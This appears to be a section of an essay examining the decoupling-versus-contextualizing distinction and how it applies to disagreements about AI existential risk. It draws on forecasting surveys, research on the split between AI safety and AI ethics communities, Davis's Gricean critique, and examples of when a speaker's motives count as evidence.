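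The Forecasting Research Institute compared more people in an adversarial collaboration, in which forecasters concerned about AI and skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The organizers defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse starting before 2100 that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median skeptic gave this a 0.12% chance. To check whether the strict definition explained the results, the organizers also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32% among the concerned forecasters and 1% among the skeptics.

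Questions like these leave very little room for contextualizing, because the answer is a number for a specified outcome, regardless of who is warning about it or who profits. The two groups' answers still differed by a factor of 32. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics. The organizers called this question highly imperfect, because it also covers futures in which people choose to defer to AI advisers. Even so, a gap of four centuries suggests that the groups expect very different things from the technology. A taste for abstract argument could still have shaped those expectations.

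Evidence about researchers is harder to interpret. AI safety researchers mostly study the dangers of very capable systems, while AI ethics researchers mostly study present harms such as biased decisions. An analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025 found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of these communities, and about 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. The split looks real, since only about half of collaborations would stay within one community if the two were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random. But people write papers with colleagues, so differences in training, employers and funding could produce the same split even if both groups think the same way.

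Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers had long worked on injustice and tangible harms, and safety researchers had mostly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities, but both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The study deliberately left aside the two communities' worldviews, which are what the hypothesis is about, because studying them would take anthropological or sociological research.

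The general public is the biggest problem for the hypothesis. Many US adults tell pollsters they are worried that AI could threaten human survival. Most university students fail Stanovich's puzzle about roses, so it is hard to believe that most of these worried adults are unusually good at decoupling. Many of them have probably never heard the five-step argument. Their worry may come from films, news reports or distrust of technology companies. That distrust can lead one person to dismiss a company's warning as advertising and another to fear what the company is building.

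Public worry of this kind doesn't settle the narrower claim that decouplers are more easily persuaded by the five-step argument itself. To test that claim, researchers would have to measure people's ability to decouple separately from their inclination to, and then show everyone the same five steps. They would tell some participants that an AI company wrote the argument, and others that an academic with no stake in the industry did. If the claim is right, the attribution should make little difference to decouplers, and they should accept the conclusion more often than other participants. The second result doesn't follow from the first, because a reader who ignores the attribution may still think the third step is false.

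## What does the distinction get wrong or leave out?

### Everyone uses context

Nearly everyone expects a speaker to address some of the context, but they disagree about which parts are relevant. The distinction seems instead to divide people who care about context from people who don't. Davis (2019) called this a false dichotomy in *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, a reply to Leong on LessWrong.

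Davis relied on the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Suppose a guest asks where the washing machine is, and the host says it's by the stairs, knowing that it's broken. The host has said nothing false, but even the most committed decoupler would be annoyed to find the machine broken and learn that the host knew. People usually ask for a washing machine because they want to wash something, and Grice thought that people in a conversation expect each other to supply as much information as a relevant answer needs, and no more. The host's answer therefore conveys that the machine works, unless the host adds that it doesn't.

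Davis imagined two conversations that use Leong's original statistic, that blue-eyed people commit murder at twice the usual rate. In the first, Judith cites it to warn her niece Della, who is looking forward to a third date with a blue-eyed man. Davis guesses that the man's eye color might raise Della's risk of being murdered from one in a million to one in 500,000. Judith is wrong to mention the statistic because she is frightening Della over almost nothing, and she would be wrong even if nobody minded an insult to blue-eyed people. In the second, someone asks a documentary maker why so many of the murderers in a film have blue eyes, and the statistic answers the question. The same rule about relevance covers both cases, whether or not anyone present is a decoupler.

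The same rule also explains why Ngo's philosophers and policy audiences hear a comparison differently, since they are usually trying to answer different questions.

Davis worried that talk of "contextualizing norms" would give people a respectable way to derail any discussion they disliked, by demanding one disclaimer after another. In its original wording, Leong's *Decoupling vs Contextualising Norms* left room for this. It said that people may reasonably expect a speaker to address "certain contextual factors or implications", and two people can agree to that while each has different factors in mind.

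Leong later rewrote both definitions and added Davis's essay to the recommended reading. The original decoupling norm let speakers demand that others consider a claim "free of any context or potential implications", which nobody can do even with a remark about a washing machine. Under the revised norm, in *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, only the truth of a claim has to be judged separately from its implications, so listeners can use context to work out what the claim means. This is an improvement, but the contextualizing norm still refers to "certain contextual factors", and Leong says that choosing them takes wisdom. Davis doesn't do much better, and admits that the essay leaves relevance a "black box".

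A commenter on the essay objected that contextualizers often care about a statement's consequences rather than its implicature. A researcher may publish a statistic with a disclaimer that no reader could misunderstand, and a newspaper may still print the number without it. Grice's theory of implicature doesn't address whether the researcher should publish given that risk.

Davis answered with two invented partisans. Geraldine belongs to a coalition with many green-eyed supporters and demands a disclaimer whenever someone says something unflattering about green-eyed people. Paulette does the same for purple-eyed people. Both women would score the same on a scale of how much people contextualize, yet they object to different sentences. Similarly, one person may ask who profits when an AI company warns of extinction, and another may ask only when a company promises that its product is safe.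 To predict their objections, we need to know which side they are on. Davis allowed that some people might contextualize more than others regardless of the subject, but didn't think this was obvious.

Some LessWrong users still found the terms useful. One of them nominated Leong's post for the site's review of the best writing of 2018 and said the terms had helped in heated discussions. Davis, who had mostly seen "contextualizing norms" used for stonewalling, asked for examples. The nominator could offer only one Facebook thread, which is thin evidence that the terms are useful. A reviewer of Davis's essay argued more convincingly that Leong had set out to describe a clash people run into, and that the description could be accurate even if one of the two norms is a bad one.

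### Is contextualizing one thing?

A reviewer of Leong's post understood what decoupling is but was unsure what a contextualizer is. Decoupling means taking a single statement and checking whether it makes sense by itself. The reviewer could think of several quite different kinds of people who don't do this. Storytellers work through association, publicists and politicians use context as a tool or a weapon, and others try in good faith to judge what a situation calls for. It isn't clear that these groups have anything in common except that they don't decouple.

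The reviewer suspected that most people talk for several purposes at once, and that a fairly small group has learned to consider single statements separately from those purposes. If so, everyone else has in common only the lack of that skill, like people who don't speak Finnish. Nerst's term "low-decoupler" would then fit them better than "contextualizer", although he and Keer both described contextualizing as a talent in its own right.

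Researchers could test whether a single label makes sense by rating many discussions for storytelling, spin and good-faith caution, then running a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits behind many measurements. If the three behaviors tended to occur together, the single label would make sense. The reviewer proposed such a study and offered guesses about the result, but no data.

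Another LessWrong user tried to repair the definition by proposing that contextualizing means thinking about a statement's consequences separately from whether it is true. This gives a single scale and fits the argument over murder statistics well. But it leaves out people who look at context to find out whether a statement is true, such as someone who asks who paid for a study.

### When the speaker is part of the evidence

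In February 2020 the biologist Richard Dawkins tweeted that people could deplore eugenics on moral grounds but that it would still work in practice, as it does for cows, dogs and roses. Many people were outraged. The journalist Tom Chivers used Nerst's distinction to explain the outrage: Dawkins had separated a biological question from a moral one, and his critics had refused to.

That month, a LessWrong commenter offered a reason for the refusal. Factual statements are often strong evidence of a speaker's morals and politics, because people who think eugenics is immoral have less reason to announce that it would work. Suppose 10% of a group support eugenics, and supporters are five times as likely as everyone else to post that it would work. About 36% of the people who post it will be supporters. A listener has good reason to become more than three times as suspicious of someone who posts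 it, but would be wrong about most of these people if they accused them all of supporting eugenics.

A disclaimer helps less than a high-decoupler expects, because people who hold the disclaimed view also have a reason to add one. The commenter noted that people who say "by X, I don't mean Y" often secretly believe Y, but blamed the habit of assuming this for most bad group reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson, who had complained that low-decouplers choose to hear Y, replied that weak clues may justify private suspicion, but public accusations meant to get someone fired need stronger evidence. That seems right, given the 36% figure.

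Rebecca Brown argued in a 2022 post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality*, that the speaker can also matter to whether we should believe a statement. She uses the philosopher Neil Levy's idea of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence is. If a clinical trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease, a reader should use facts from outside the result to judge how far to trust it. The reader should trust it less if the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial, and more if the methods were unusually rigorous.

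The speaker's purpose can even change whether a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models cases where a weak argument for a claim makes listeners believe it less. The model predicts that this should happen only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to choose the strongest evidence available. An experiment called the Stick Contest measured how much the effect depended on participants' expectations of the speaker, and this model accounted for their answers better than rival models.

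Suppose a company runs three safety tests on an AI system and shows the public only the best result, 55 out of 100. Anyone who knows how companies choose what to show can infer that the other two scores were no higher. If an independent inspector had picked one of the three results at random, the same 55 would not set an upper limit on the others. A listener who judged the number by itself would miss this difference and estimate the other scores less accurately.

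Knowing who accepts or rejects an argument helps a person who can't judge the arguments about AI directly. In response to a call for a shutdown of AI development, a self-described layperson wrote on LessWrong that some very smart people in the field, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, seemed to put the risk at basically zero, while others were very worried. The layperson wanted to know why before supporting a shutdown, and knew that readers there would prefer them to weigh the arguments without looking at who held them. But an argument that has failed to convince people with better judgment may contain a flaw that a layperson can't see.

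That is sound reasoning when the question is beyond the reader and the experts have a record of answering similar questions correctly. Most people rightly believe climate scientists without checking their models. With AI, it is doubtful that the experts have such a record. One person pointed out in reply that arguments about extinction are closer to philosophy than to science, since their terms are informal and nobody has a tested model of how such a catastrophe would unfold. Expertise in today's systems may not carry over to much more capable ones.

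Deferring to experts also requires knowing how many of them hold each view. The layperson understood from LeCun that only a very small minority of experts argued that the danger was real. But in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, 38% to 51% of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave extinction or a comparable disaster at least a 10% chance. Someone who defers to the field as a whole should therefore be fairly worried.

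Considering who is speaking replaces thinking when a reader uses it to skip a step they could check. Another reply gave the example of people who had argued that AGI is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which say roughly that no method does best on every possible problem. A dangerous AI would need to do well only on the problems it actually met, and a reader can see this without a degree in computer science, however eminent the person making the argument. The same writer advised asking Yudkowsky what was wrong with LeCun's arguments rather than why LeCun disagreed. The second question tends to produce what C. S. Lewis called "Bulverism", explaining how someone came to be wrong without first showing that they are.

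A reader can also cheat by checking only one side's motives. An AI company may profit from making its product sound powerful, and its engineers may benefit from believing that the product is safe. The layperson did this a little, noting that Yudkowsky might have a motive to lie about how many researchers agreed with him, without accusing him of lying, but not asking whether LeCun might have a motive to lie too.

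### What decoupling can miss

Decouplers make mistakes too, and Maxwell Tabarrok described one in 2024, using the example of a law that would allow doctors to help patients die. He belongs to a community that prizes decoupling, and he thinks decoupling is right far more often than not.

A decoupler judges a law allowing assisted dying by comparing two worlds that are identical except for the law. If people's preferences stay the same, one more option can't make them worse off, because they will take it only if they prefer it to the alternatives. The world with the law is therefore better. But a democracy can't pass the law without a campaign, and a campaign changes what people think about suicide, even if it only makes them think about it for the first time. Tabarrok accepts the reasoning for fixed preferences, but argues that the comparison leaves out this cultural change, which could easily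 matter more than the legal one. He doesn't claim that this counts for or against assisted dying, since the change could be good or bad.

A similar mistake is possible in AI policy. Suppose a government is considering a license for AI systems used in hospitals. Without the license, 100 hospitals would use such a system, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year, so we should expect two failures. The license requires tests that halve the chance to 1%. If everything else stays the same, the expected number falls to one, and the license looks like an obvious improvement.

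But to win votes, the law's supporters spend two years telling the public that licensed systems are safe. Hospitals believe them, and 300 now install a licensed system. If each system has a 1% chance of failing, we should expect three failures, more than before. The extra systems may still do enough good to outweigh the added failures, and a different campaign could have made hospitals more cautious. Either way, an analyst who changed the law but kept the number of hospitals at 100 would get the expected number of failures wrong.

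The analyst's mistake was to hold the wrong thing fixed. Isolating things wasn't the problem, since the corrected calculation does that too. People who are good at decoupling are well placed to fix this mistake once they notice it, but they may need someone who thinks about stories and reputations to point it out.

### Do the labels flatter the people who use them?

Most of the people who write about decoupling are good at it, or believe they are. Brown observes that the discussion has come mainly from the rationalist community, whose members naturally see themselves as high-decouplers. She notes that Nerst first called decoupling a skill that the other side lacked, though he revised this in a follow-up post. Her impression is that he and Chivers must work to avoid calling it more rational. The reviewer who couldn't define "contextualizer" favored decoupling more openly, proposing "jumbled"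 as a replacement term and admitting to thinking less of people who communicate that way. Leong disliked the proposed word because people would resent it.

People may be tempted to use a label that flatters their own side instead of answering an objection. Someone who believes in the danger of misaligned superintelligence can decide that a critic is a low-decoupler who can't follow an abstract argument, and never check whether a step in that argument is weak. This is Bulverism again, and it also judges a claim by the person who makes it, which is what the critic is accused of doing. Calling Pinker a low-decoupler would not have answered his objections, since he argued about the premises and still rejected the conclusion. Critics can make the same mistake by dismissing anyone who calmly discusses billions of deaths as too cold to be worth hearing.

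The best defense of the terms is that they can help a speaker be understood. The user who nominated Leong's post valued being able to call a particular conversation high-decoupling and send newcomers a link explaining what that meant. Used this way, the term describes what the speaker is asking for on one occasion, without judging how well anyone thinks. Another commenter, who chooses between decoupling and contextualizing according to audience and purpose, welcomed Davis's essay for treating them as tactics rather than personal traits.

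An AI researcher testifying before a legislature could follow Ngo's advice and make their position on the policies clear from the start. If a legislator then asks who funds the research, the researcher can answer and return to the argument. The researcher can do both without deciding whether the legislator is a decoupler or a contextualizer.
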